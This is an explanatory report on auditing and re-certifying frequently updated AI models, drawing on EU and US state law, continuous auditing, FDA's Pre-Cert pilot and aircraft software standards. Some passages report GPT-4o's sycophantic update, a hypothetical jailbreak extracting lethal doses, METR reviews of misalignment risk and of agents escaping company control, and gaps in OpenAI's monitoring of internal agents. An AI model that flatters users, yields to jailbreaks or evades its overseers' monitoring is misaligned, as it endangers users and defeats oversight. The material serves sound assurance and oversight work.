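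For the original developer, the Commission takes a broader view of what counts as the same model. A model's life begins with its large pre-training run and generally includes any further training by the same developer, before or after release. A year's 52 weekly versions could therefore be one model in law, even if their medical advice differed. The developer must still keep its documentation up to date and, if its model counts as posing systemic risk under the Act, keep assessing and reducing that risk.

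A threshold for computing power is easy to apply and lets companies know for certain who is responsible. But it measures how much computing power went into a change, and the experiments with insecure code showed that a change that takes little computing power can do a lot of harm. The Commission didn't design its one-third figure for deciding whether to retest medical advice, so an insurer shouldn't use it for that.

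### "Substantially modified" in US state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The largest developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

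The law doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires the largest developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Outsiders can then compare a developer's rule with its behaviour, which is an improvement on an unwritten rule. But a developer could set the threshold so high that few changes reach it, and still follow its own rule. No authority approves changes in advance, and when a change does cross the threshold, the developer must publish a new report but doesn't have to arrange outside testing.

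Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, was about discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. It defined a substantial modification as a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. Like the EU's Act, it made an exception for systems that keep learning, if somebody had decided on the changes at the time of the first impact assessment and documented them. A company that used such a system had to complete a new impact assessment within 90 days after a substantial modification became available. The weekly chatbot would have gone through another 12 versions in that time.

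### Continuous auditing

Under continuous auditing-based conformity assessment (CABCA), people approve the measurement method in advance, and computers apply it repeatedly. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, notes that traditional audits typically take place every six to twelve months. The chatbot that is updated weekly would go through at least 26 versions between audits.

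The European standards body ETSI published a specification for the method in January 2026, ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026). For the medicines chatbot, it would work roughly like this:

1. The developer collects the requirements from laws, standards and customers. One could be that dangerous answers stay below 5 in 1,000.
2. It turns each requirement into a measurement with a threshold and a schedule. It might specify an automatic test of 1,000 conversations. The insurer and other interested parties review and approve this method.
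3. Software collects the evidence and compares it with the thresholds. This happens whenever the developer deploys a new model, at agreed times, and after warning signs such as a sudden change in users' questions.
4. If the results meet the thresholds, the chatbot keeps its conformity status. If they don't, the status changes or the chatbot loses it.

A certification body can connect its own software to the results and issue what ETSI calls a "living certificate", which the software could renew or revoke automatically. A company that rents its model from a supplier can also include the supplier's current status among its measurements, so its own assessment will show if the supplier loses that status.

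Every new model gets tested under CABCA, so nobody has to judge whether new weights are important enough to test. However, the tests cover only what the approved method measures, so they could miss a problem like sycophancy in every release. People review the method itself only at the start and after "significant changes" to the system, its data or its requirements. ETSI doesn't define "significant" in its list of terms, so someone still has to judge which changes are important enough to require a review of the method.

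The developer also sets the scope, turns the requirements into measurements and runs the infrastructure that produces the evidence. ETSI requires the developer to document how uncertain the measurements are, including any uncertainty from AI in the testing tools. This is important for the chatbot because another model would probably grade its answers. But an outside body that receives only the results is relying on the developer's measurements, much as in the accountants' attestation engagements.

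### Safety cases that respond to changes

Picardi and colleagues would use the safety case to decide what needs retesting. They build a monitor for each of its assumptions that could become false. For example, if engineers trained a speech recogniser only on adult voices, the monitor should detect when a child speaks.

A review starts when a monitor raises a warning or a developer wants to improve the model. Experts work out which parts of the safety case the change affects and record their reasoning in a change impact report. They may decide to restrict how people use the system instead of changing the model. If they decide to retrain it, they plan the training and the new checks together to keep as much of the old safety case valid as possible.

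The idea of transfer assurance comes from transfer learning, in which engineers keep large parts of a neural network fixed and retrain the rest. Picardi and colleagues present it as a concept with open problems. The comparison has limits, because a network's behaviour can still change when most of its weights stay fixed, since every answer also depends on the weights that change. An assessor of the medicines chatbot would still need evidence that the untested parts of the safety case were unaffected.

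A developer can automate some of this work. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes writing safety claims in a format that software can read. Each claim contains a property, the measurement method, the result, the test conditions and the hash of the tested file. If the developer changes the weights, the claim does not carry over unchanged to the new file. Before each release, software checks the claims against a policy and blocks the release if a claim is missing or too weak.

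For example, the policy might require the chatbot to resist more than 95% of jailbreaks. It also needs rules for combining claims about parts into a claim about the whole. In one of Zhao's examples, two models vote on an answer. If their robustness scores are 0.8 and 0.6, a cautious rule gives the pair 0.6. Whoever writes such a rule has to show that it holds, since the model and the search tool in the earlier example of the adult dose would both have had good scores.

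The assessor can also adjust what the system is allowed to do. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone that is first allowed to fly only over countryside in daylight. If it performs well, it may later fly over towns or at night, and it can lose those permissions if its performance gets worse. Similarly, the insurer could start by allowing only questions about medicines sold without a prescription. After an update that it hasn't fully assessed, the insurer could return to that narrower use for a few weeks.

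### One update of the weekly chatbot

Suppose that the developer improved the chatbot over the summer and the assessor fully tested version 40 on 5 October. It gave one dangerous answer in 1,000 conversations. The insurer wants the true rate to be below 5 in 1,000 and puts its remaining doubt at 5%. It will accept up to 10%. (This example is invented too.)

The insurer and the developer have also agreed on a change plan. The developer may train the model further on up to 50,000 recent conversations and correct spelling and formatting in the system prompt. Each new version has to answer 300 difficult questions about medicines. Its number of dangerous answers may not exceed version 40's or the previous version's by more than two. The insurer adds 1% of doubt for each update that follows the plan and passes.

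For version 43, due on 26 October, the developer wants to train the model on September's conversations and add an instruction to keep answers under 100 words. The assessor goes through the questions in order:

| Question | Decision | Version 43 as proposed | Version 43 without the new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do all the hashes and settings match version 42? | If yes, keep the conclusion until it expires or a condition fails | No | No, the weights are new |
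| Does the update add a use, user group or tool, or weaken a safeguard? | If yes, reassess fully | No | No |
| Does the plan list every change? | If no, reassess fully | No, it does not cover the length of answers | Yes |
| Does the version pass the retest at the first attempt? | If no, hold it back and reassess fully | Not reached | Yes: 4 dangerous answers, compared with 4 for version 42 and 3 for version 40 |
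| Is the total doubt still 10% or less? | If no, reassess fully | Not reached | Yes: 5% + 3 × 1% = 8% |

The developer can send the whole update for a full reassessment, or release the new weights on time and save the instruction for later. The second seems better because short answers may leave out warnings, and the retest wasn't designed to check for that. The retest must use the exact combination of weights and prompt that the developer will release.

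Version 45 will bring the doubt to 10%, so version 46 will need a full reassessment on 16 November, even if the update looks trivial. The insurer will need about nine full assessments a year instead of 52. But the schedule depends heavily on d, which nobody has measured. If d were 2%, the insurer would need a full reassessment every three weeks, and if it were 0.5%, every eleven weeks. The insurer should ask for evidence before it accepts a low value of d.

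The plan also needs a rule for emergencies. If somebody publishes a prompt that makes the chatbot reveal lethal doses, members are safer when the developer repairs the filter that night. The insurer could allow the repair immediately, suspend the previous assessment's conclusion and require a retest within two days. Without such a rule, the developer would have a reason to delay urgent repairs.

### No agreed threshold for a material change

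The table gives a clear result because the insurer and the developer agreed on a list, but the industry as a whole has no such agreement. Financial auditors often start from a rule of thumb, such as 5% of profit before tax, when they judge whether an error matters. For AI, Brundage and colleagues report no consensus on what should trigger a new certification, such as how much a model's capabilities would have to change. A chatbot also has no single quantity like profit, since the same update may make it better at drug interactions and worse at recognising an overdose.

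The simplest way for a developer to avoid reassessment is to divide a large change into small ones. Suppose that a certificate requires reassessment only if the rate of dangerous answers rises by more than 10% from one version to the next. A developer that released a new version every week, each with a 9% rise, would never trigger it. Comparing each version with the last fully assessed one would reveal the drift in the second week, when the total rise reached about 19%, if the test was sensitive enough to measure it.

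A developer could also write a plan broad enough to cover any update, such as "retraining to improve quality". If the threshold depended on test results, the developer could choose tests that were unlikely to show a difference, or repeat them until the new version passed. If the certificate listed only the weights and the system prompt, the developer could make the change in the routing or the search tool instead. None of this requires bad intentions. Engineers under pressure to release may believe that their update is too small to matter, as Anthropic's did when they limited the length of Claude Code's answers.

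If the threshold were so strict that every corrected typo suspended the certificate, the insurer would soon ignore the suspensions. Brundage and colleagues also caution auditors against overreacting to changes. A sensible compromise is to treat a change as material unless it is on a short list both sides agreed on. The assessor should also be able to choose some of the retest questions without telling the developer.

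Even then, the developer usually decides first whether an update is on the list. The assessor should therefore ask for a record of every change the developer considered immaterial, including the reason and who decided, and fully test a few of those versions, chosen at random.

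## Auditing how a developer builds and releases models

The insurer's arrangement with the chatbot developer depends on the developer's staff to classify each update, run the retest and hold back versions that fail. The insurer sees only what they send it, so an auditor has to examine the developer to find out whether they do these things. The auditor chooses criteria, maps the developer's controls, and tests whether the controls are well designed and whether they worked on a sample of releases. The auditor also interviews staff and reports the exceptions.

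### Choosing criteria and mapping controls

The auditor needs a rule that a release can clearly break. "The developer takes safety seriously" won't do. The insurer could propose this one (the details are invented):

> Before each release, staff run the medicines test on the exact weights, system prompt and filter settings they will release. They hold back any version that goes over the limit. The head of safety receives the results at least a day before release and approves the release in writing.

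The auditor should also decide, before reading the records, what counts as a breach, such as a missing result, a test of a different file or an approval dated after the release. Otherwise, it will be easy to excuse a late approval.

The auditor next maps the controls, which are the steps that should prevent or catch a problem. They do this by following one model version from training to retirement and asking at each stage who does what and where the evidence is.

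| Stage | Controls to look for | Records the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Approval of new data; a search for test questions in it | Data sources, training log, earlier checkpoint, hash of the new weights |
| Testing | A fixed limit; a ban on rerunning a test until it passes | The test plan, the hash tested, every run (including failed and abandoned ones), graders' notes |
| Release decision | A named person who can refuse | What that person received and when, the written decision, any objections |
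| Deployment | Software that blocks versions without a passing test | Server logs, history of settings, list of people who can bypass the block |
| Monitoring | Alerts, with deadlines for responding | Alerts, complaints, incident reports, times of each rollback |
| Later changes | A rule for deciding which changes are material | Every change, including those that staff considered immaterial, with the reason and who decided |

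Server logs are especially useful because software writes them automatically, whereas staff may prepare other documents with the auditor in mind. The auditor can compare the logs with the developer's list of releases to check whether the list omits any releases.

### Testing design and operation

To test the design of a control, the auditor asks whether it would work if everybody followed it. Suppose the rule required a medicines test "for each version" but didn't mention hashes. Staff could test a file, train the model a little more and release the result without breaking the rule. The design would also be weak if the head of product could overrule the head of safety without leaving a record.

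A well-designed control can still fail in practice, so the auditor also tests its operating effectiveness, meaning whether it worked over a period. American accountants separate design from operation in their SOC 2 reports, which cover security and related controls at service companies. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, usually several months. A buyer who is told only that a company has a SOC 2 report should ask which type it is.

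Anthropic has described a serious failure of the second kind. The company uses classifiers to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons, and it first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers didn't run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. The roughly 50,000 contractors were rating the models' answers to provide training data. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, explains that a software setting meant only for Anthropic's employees had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

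An auditor who tested the classifiers on the public product could have found them working. Sampling the monitoring logs wouldn't have helped either, because they didn't include the contractors' conversations. The auditor would have had to list every route by which people reach the models, then try a forbidden question on each. Anthropic hadn't considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report.

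After finding the fault, Anthropic used another model to search the stored conversations. The search flagged 1,197 conversations, 757 of them from the company's own teams. Staff read 62 closely and found no clearly malicious use. Anthropic acknowledged that the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems existed.

Automated controls need a different kind of test from manual ones. If software is supposed to block every release that lacks a passing result, the auditor can try to release a harmless dummy version without one. If the software blocks it, the control works that day. To cover the rest of the year, the auditor has to check who changed the software and how often anyone bypassed it. A manual control can fail whenever someone is tired or in a hurry, so the auditor needs to check many occasions when it should have been applied.

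### What 59 clean releases show

Suppose a developer releases a new version every working day, or 250 a year. The auditor picks 59 at random, checks all the records for each, and finds no breach of the rule. If 5% of releases had breached it, the probability of 59 clean picks would have been:

0.95^59 = 4.8%

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of releases breached the rule. With 58 picks, the probability would be 5.1%, just missing the usual standard. The formula is the same as for clean test conversations, with releases in place of conversations.

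The formula treats the releases as a sample from an endless supply, but with only 250 the auditor can calculate the probabilities exactly. A bad release escapes only if it is among the 191 that the auditor didn't pick. If there are D bad releases, the probability that they all escape is a product of D fractions:

191/250 × 190/249 × 189/248 × …

| Bad releases in the year | Probability that the sample contains none of them |
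|---|---|
| 1 | 76% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 10 | 6.4% |
| 11 | 4.8% |

At 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out 11 or more bad releases but not 10. If there were 10, all 10 would be among the 191 unchecked releases, so about one in 19 of those would be bad.

The result therefore describes the year's releases as a group. An insurer that uses only the 14 May version can't conclude from this result that staff tested that version properly, unless it was in the sample. Even then, the auditor has established only that the version's release followed the rule, not that the version gives safe advice.

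A single exception makes a large difference. If one of the 59 releases breached the rule, the auditor could no longer rule out 17 bad releases in the year. Even if the developer has a good explanation, the auditor can't replace that release with another.

Sampling saves little work when there are few releases. The chatbot released weekly had 26 versions from January to June. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% breached the rule, the auditor would have to check 20 of them and might as well check all 26. For a full year of 52 versions, the auditor would have to check 33.

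These calculations also require a complete list of releases, a random sample from it and an auditor who recognises every breach. If the developer picks the 59 releases, the 95% figure no longer holds. If the developer changes its procedure during the year, the auditor should sample the periods before and after the change separately. For example, if the developer replaced its release software in July and the new software is worse, a sample from the whole year would mix good months with bad ones.

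The auditor will usually also want to examine some releases that a random sample might miss, such as emergency repairs, releases just before a holiday and versions that failed their first test. These are worth checking for breaches, but the auditor has to report the results separately because these releases weren't chosen at random.

### Interviews and exceptions

Auditors can interview staff to learn what they didn't write down. After a release like the sycophantic GPT-4o update, an auditor could ask testers whether they had misgivings and then check whether those reached the person who approved the release.

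The auditor should interview people separately and ask about particular events. "Tell me about the last version that failed" is a better question than "Do you test every version?", which is easy to answer with a plain yes, because it gets the auditor a date, names and an account to compare with the records. If the head of safety can't name a release that she refused or delayed, the auditor can look for versions that went over the limit and find out who approved them. The auditor should choose whom to interview and include the engineers who handle releases at night, because managers may know only the official procedure.

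METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew partly on interviews with key employees. An interview alone is weak evidence that a control worked, since people may misremember or want to protect a colleague.

The auditor then reports every breach as an exception, even if the developer has since fixed the problem. Suppose staff released version 17 at 9 a.m. one Monday, and its medicines test finished at 3 p.m. that day. Although the version passed, releasing it was a breach because nobody knew the result yet. The auditor would find out why the test was late. If another team had been using the servers, the auditor would also check other weeks when the servers were busy. The auditor should report the rule, the facts, the cause and the developer's response, and state whether the exception changes the overall conclusion.

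### Four sets of criteria

The insurer wrote its own rule, but an auditor can also use criteria that others have published.

ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for AI management systems, requires an organisation to assess its AI risks and the effects of its systems on people and society, carry out internal audits, have senior managers review the results, and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, covering areas such as data, testing, event logs and suppliers. The organisation writes a statement of applicability, which records the controls it uses and its reasons for leaving any out. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. A company can have just one part of its business certified, so readers need the certificate's scope and the statement of applicability to know what it covers.

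Once it applies, Article 17 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system with written procedures under 13 headings. These include design control, data management, testing before, during and after development, monitoring after sale, reporting of serious incidents, and a statement of who is responsible for what. Providers will also have to describe how they manage modifications, so an auditor could check their method for sorting updates.

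European standards bodies have drafted a standard for this duty, prEN 18286. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 may have many of the necessary procedures, but ISO/IEC 42001 is for managing AI in line with an organisation's own objectives. prEN 18286 is for meeting the Act's requirements for each high-risk system, which protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If the European Commission accepts the finished standard and publishes its reference, companies that follow it will be legally presumed to meet the parts of the Act it covers.

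Developers of general-purpose models can sign the EU's Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models that pose systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. A signatory writes a framework describing how it will assess and limit these risks, and reviews it at least once a year. Before releasing a model, it also sends the Commission's AI Office a report on that model. It must update the report when something undermines the report's reasoning, and normally at least every six months for its most capable model. Signatories therefore provide evidence about both the company and each model. They are also expected to assign responsibility for risk to particular people and to give their boards some form of assurance that the arrangements work.

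The last set of criteria is the developer's own safety framework, a published document about which abilities the developer considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. An auditor can check whether the developer did what it promised, but the developer wrote the promises and can revise them.

| Criteria | Who decides how much risk is acceptable? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation | A certification body, if the organisation wants a certificate |
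| AI Act, Article 17, with prEN 18286 | The provider, within the Act's requirements | The provider itself or an approved outside body, depending on the system |
| Code of Practice | The developer, with reasons it must give the AI Office | The AI Office, with outside evaluators for some model tests |
| Developer's own framework | The developer | Whoever the developer invites, unless a law requires an audit |

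None of the four would establish whether 5 dangerous answers in 1,000 are too many, so the insurer still has to add its own limit to the contract.

### Reports about a period instead of a model

Developers have usually published their safety evidence when they release a model. In 2026, with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic added company-wide risk reports every three to six months. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, these reports contain facts, threat models, evidence, safeguards, risk analyses and reviews of past decisions.

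The August 2026 report covers the period up to 15 July. It discusses an internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release, which a report tied to releases would never have covered. But it doesn't cover Claude Opus 5, which came out after that date. A buyer of that model had to rely on the evidence published with it or wait for the next periodic report.

The criteria can also change between reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes changes since the previous one, including new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. According to iXBT, the weapons threshold used to cover models that significantly help attackers, and now covers only those that can do the work of scarce human experts. An auditor who checked releases from before and after the change would have to judge each by the version in force at the time, and tell readers that the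 criteria had changed. Mowshowitz argues that nothing in the new policy is a real commitment, because Anthropic can change it whenever it likes.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a company-level assessment that METR piloted with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering the four weeks from 16 February 2026. It examined the risk that AI agents working inside these companies could begin operating outside the companies' control. Agents used by a company's own staff can pose this risk without any public release, so a check before launch would come too late. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) called regular assessments of companies more promising than assessments of one model at release.

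### The Illinois and California laws

The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires independent audits of frontier developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require them. California and New York already required these developers to publish safety information.

The audit duty applies to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. According to the National Law Review, the auditor must have proven expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflict of interest. The audit report must assess the developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the Act.

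This includes compliance with the developer's own framework, which the Act requires large frontier developers to publish and follow. The framework must cover how the company assesses catastrophic risks, who approves a release, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from its internal use of models. An auditor could turn the section on approving releases into a rule like the insurer's and check a sample of the year's releases against it. The Act doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so a company with a modest framework could get a clean report.

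Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send both to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Act also has rules about auditors' access and keeping the results. A developer that fails to get an audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, so the published findings may worry developers more than the fine.

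California's two laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, deal with who may audit, but neither requires a developer to have an audit. SB 813 creates a voluntary status called "independent verification organization" for auditors that show expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state.

Both laws define a "covered AI audit" as an audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company has put in place for an AI system or model and needs in order to comply with state law (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). An earlier draft of SB 813 had defined it as an audit of whether the system or model itself met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. A committee analysis by the California State Assembly describes another draft, under which auditors would have verified whether the model complied with the law.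 California's legislators thus moved from artifact assurance to process assurance. A laboratory that only runs the medicines test on version 31 probably isn't conducting a covered audit and wouldn't have to register for that work.

Legislators also reduced the legal value of an audit as they revised SB 813. An early version let a company use its model's certificate as a defence against a claim for injury or damage. A later version made the certificate grounds for presuming that the company had taken reasonable care, unless the other side proved otherwise. The final law makes an audit under a recognised standard relevant to such a case but not conclusive. A court can therefore consider a clean audit of the chatbot's developer and still find that the developer was careless with version 31.

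AB 1405 has the more detailed rules for the audit itself. According to the text published by CalMatters, the report must include:

- the scope, objectives and results, with the documents that support the results;
- possible remedies for each deficiency, where appropriate;
- whether the company has put its internal safety standards into practice and kept to them;
- the limits of the audit, including anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in access;
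- a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law.

The item on limits should help readers most. An auditor who saw only the developer's summaries of its tests will have to disclose that.

Auditors can't examine their own earlier work or look for a job with the company during the audit. An auditing firm can't assign anyone who played a major role at the company in what is being audited during the previous 12 months. The firm must keep its evidence for at least ten years. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards instead of some of these rules. Under SB 813, the company being assessed may pay a verification organisation at market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result.

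AB 1405 bans unregistered covered audits from 1 January 2029. Mondaq reports that an executive order in September brought the register's opening forward to 2027. The order also calls for the responsible agency to advise by 16 November 2026 on stronger measures, such as placing verifiers inside frontier companies.

California's AB 1405 requires auditors to list the California laws under which they work when they register, so an audit done solely for Illinois may not count as a covered audit in California. AB 1405 also requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so they must choose their own methods where none exist.

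### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Until the Illinois duty begins, outside reviews of frontier developers depend mostly on what each company allows. The terms can vary considerably, even among METR's reviews of Anthropic. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. They call their October review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions.

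METR had far more access for a review published on 5 November. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence because it could have helped competitors, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust. METR could at least disclose which findings relied on redacted material.

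A review can be useful even when the reviewer has no power to stop anything. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic planned changes, and METR updated its review to account for them. METR has also tested how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally, and found gaps.

The October review looked at Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the claim was right, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic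 withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So the conclusion about the company rested largely on its models' limited capabilities. If safeguards had been the main reason for the low risk, the conclusion might have applied to the next model too, provided the company kept them running and they still worked on that model. But Anthropic could invalidate a conclusion based on limited capabilities by training a more capable model, even if it followed all its procedures.

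It may not take long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the November review, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anyone who relies on the October conclusion should therefore treat it as valid only until Anthropic starts using a model that is clearly more capable than those of July. Checking whether that has happened requires testing the new model.

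## Why a certified process can still produce an unsafe product

Suppose an auditor checks all 26 of the chatbot's releases from January to June and finds that staff followed the release rule every time. The insurer would like to conclude that the chatbot gives safe advice about medicines, but it has to assume several more things first:

- The medicines test covers the dangers that members really face. (OpenAI's launch tests missed GPT-4o's sycophancy.)
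- The limit is strict enough, and the graders recognise a dangerous answer when they see one.
- The auditor saw the process that staff actually use.
- What worked for most versions also worked for the one now in the app.

People who rely on process assurance, including Kim and colleagues, usually combine all of this into one premise, that a good process makes good products. The FDA spent five years finding out how far it could rely on that premise.

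### FDA's attempt to approve the company first

FDA normally reviews medical software product by product. In July 2017 it launched the Software Precertification pilot, or Pre-Cert, to see whether it could look mainly at the company instead. It would appraise how a company builds software, decide whether each of the company's products needed review, keep any review short, and monitor the product in use. The final report, FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), states the premise that companies that apply suitable processes consistently and rigorously produce safe, effective, high-quality software.

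Nine companies took part, including Apple, Fitbit and Samsung. The FDA stopped at nine because a paperwork law requires US agencies to get special approval before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions.

The appraisals began as three- or four-day visits in which staff explained how they worked. According to FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020), the agency later tried having companies send evidence in advance, partly because of the pandemic. Appraisers met engineers, clinical staff, customer service teams and human resources. Staff at some companies could show that they followed their written procedures, and staff at more mature ones could also name an occasion when their own data had led them to improve a process or a device. Appraisers learned more from figures on how processes performed over time than from the written procedures alone.

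FDA also gathered 250 candidate indicators from the visits, public comments and published research. It sorted them into nine groups: complaints, data quality, defects, use of the device, regression testing, releases, rollbacks, services and security. An insurer could borrow some of these, such as how often a developer has to withdraw a release. But when the pilot ended, FDA still had to decide which indicators an appraisal should use.

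To compare the new approach with ordinary product review, reviewers looked at both the usual applications and mock packages in which findings from the company appraisal replaced some of the software documents. The ordinary review still decided whether each product could go on sale. In 2020, FDA reported that the mock packages gave reviewers useful context, but that how much of the withheld software information they needed to reach a comparable result varied. Reviewers could work with either a bare statement that the company had passed the appraisal or a detailed report, but a medium-length summary raised more questions than it answered. Lenz (2022), in *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, noted that writing the detailed report might be as much work as writing the document it replaced.

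FDA concluded that a thorough appraisal could reduce the number of product reviews and shorten the rest, since much of what a company submits about its development process is the same for every product. But it found that an appraisal couldn't replace product-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity "for all moderate-risk devices", which could mean either that an appraisal is never enough for such a device or only that it isn't always enough. Lenz read the finding as support for continued review of moderate-risk devices. FDA wasn't even ready to say which low-risk devices could be sold after an appraisal alone.

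Clinical performance was the sticking point because an appraiser can't judge it from how a company's engineers work. A careful company might make two apps, one that detects irregular heartbeats and one that checks moles for cancer, and its engineers might control versions and fix faults equally well for both. To find out whether the second app recognises a melanoma on dark skin, the appraiser would still have to examine that app's data and clinical trial.

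### Legal obstacles and weak spots in the pilot

FDA ended the Pre-Cert pilot mainly because it lacked the legal power to run the programme it had designed. It had limited formal trials to De Novo applications, a route for new kinds of device, so few products were available. If it approved a device with special conditions, the same conditions would have applied to later equivalent devices from companies outside the pilot. It also couldn't make participants hand over anything that existing law didn't require. *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* (Al-Faruque, 2022) quotes the lawyer Bradley Merrill Thompson, who had warned FDA about its legal authority for years and thought it had wasted time and money. He preferred letting makers agree future changes with FDA in advance, as they now do with predetermined change control plans.

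FDA's limited legal power doesn't explain the finding about clinical performance. With more power, FDA could have appraised more companies and tried out more products, but interviewing a company about its testing habits still wouldn't have shown whether a diagnosis was right.

Faults in the pilot's design matter more to the finding. FDA deliberately left the criteria open in the first appraisals, and the results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. The agency also struggled to make different companies' information comparable. A stricter appraisal might have replaced more of the paperwork. The final report doesn't say how often the two kinds of review led to the same decision, so outsiders can't judge how close the mock packages came.

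The pilot also didn't test the premise, which would have required appraising good and bad companies and then counting their products' failures. Its nine companies couldn't provide that comparison, because they had volunteered and been chosen for a scheme meant to reward excellence. Al-Faruque adds that appraisals favour established companies, because a new one has little history to show. A safe product from a start-up could therefore do worse than a mediocre one from a company with long records.

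For the medicines chatbot, the pilot suggests that the insurer could reasonably accept one audit of version control, release approvals and incident handling for all of the developer's products. It could then use its time on each product to test the medical answers and the safeguards against attackers.

### The dispute over aircraft software

Engineers have argued for decades about whether a product's development process is a good guide to its safety. Much of the argument concerns DO-178C, the standard for software in civil aircraft, and its predecessor DO-178B. Developers assign software a level according to the worst effect its failure could have, from A (catastrophic) to E (none), and the rules are stricter for more severe effects. They must review requirements, trace each one into the code and test the result. In *AC 20-115D*, the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts compliance as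 one way to satisfy its rules for aircraft software.

*Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, by the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway, points out that no objective in DO-178C directly measures how the software affects safety. The standard is mainly about correctness, meaning whether the software meets its requirements. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) writes out the standard's unstated argument and finds that it relies on a separate safety process and on sound system requirements. If those requirements are wrong, a team can follow the standard faithfully and produce software that meets them but is still unsafe.

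A committee of the US National Research Council found in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) that mistakes in requirements cause by far the largest class of software problems, while coding errors account for only a tiny proportion of failures. The committee wrote that software "may not be declared 'dependable' based on the method by which it was constructed". It wanted developers to state exactly what their system would do and under which conditions, then support the claim with tests and analysis that outsiders could examine. McDermid had already questioned in *Software Safety* (2001) whether software built to stricter levels carried less risk, and argued for evidence about the product.

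The National Research Council cites a study of aircraft software certified to levels A and B. The main extra demand at level A is more thorough testing of each decision in the code. For example, if an alarm should sound when the aircraft is low and its wheels are up, testers must show that changing either condition by itself can change whether the alarm sounds. According to the Council, the study found no discernible difference between the two levels in the faults that remained, many of which were serious and related to safety. This is good evidence against the value of the extra testing. It doesn't show that software built to either level is as bad as software built to no standard, because both levels are strict.

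The other comparison concerned the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products. Microsoft had Windows 2000 evaluated, which took about three years and cost many millions of dollars. Its successor, Windows Server 2003, had about half the rate of critical security flaws even before it was evaluated under the scheme. The comparison is imperfect, because a newer product may differ in many ways and a member of the National Research Council committee that reported it had worked on the example at Microsoft. The Council attributed the improvement to Microsoft's development process, in which it had looked systematically for likely attacks and used tools to find errors in the code. The Common Criteria evaluators were not grading that part of the process.

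### Why testing can't settle the argument

Defenders of process standards reply that for the most critical systems, nobody can collect enough direct evidence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked through a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is:

10 hours ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.1 million years

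Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years, on average, to see one failure, which would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

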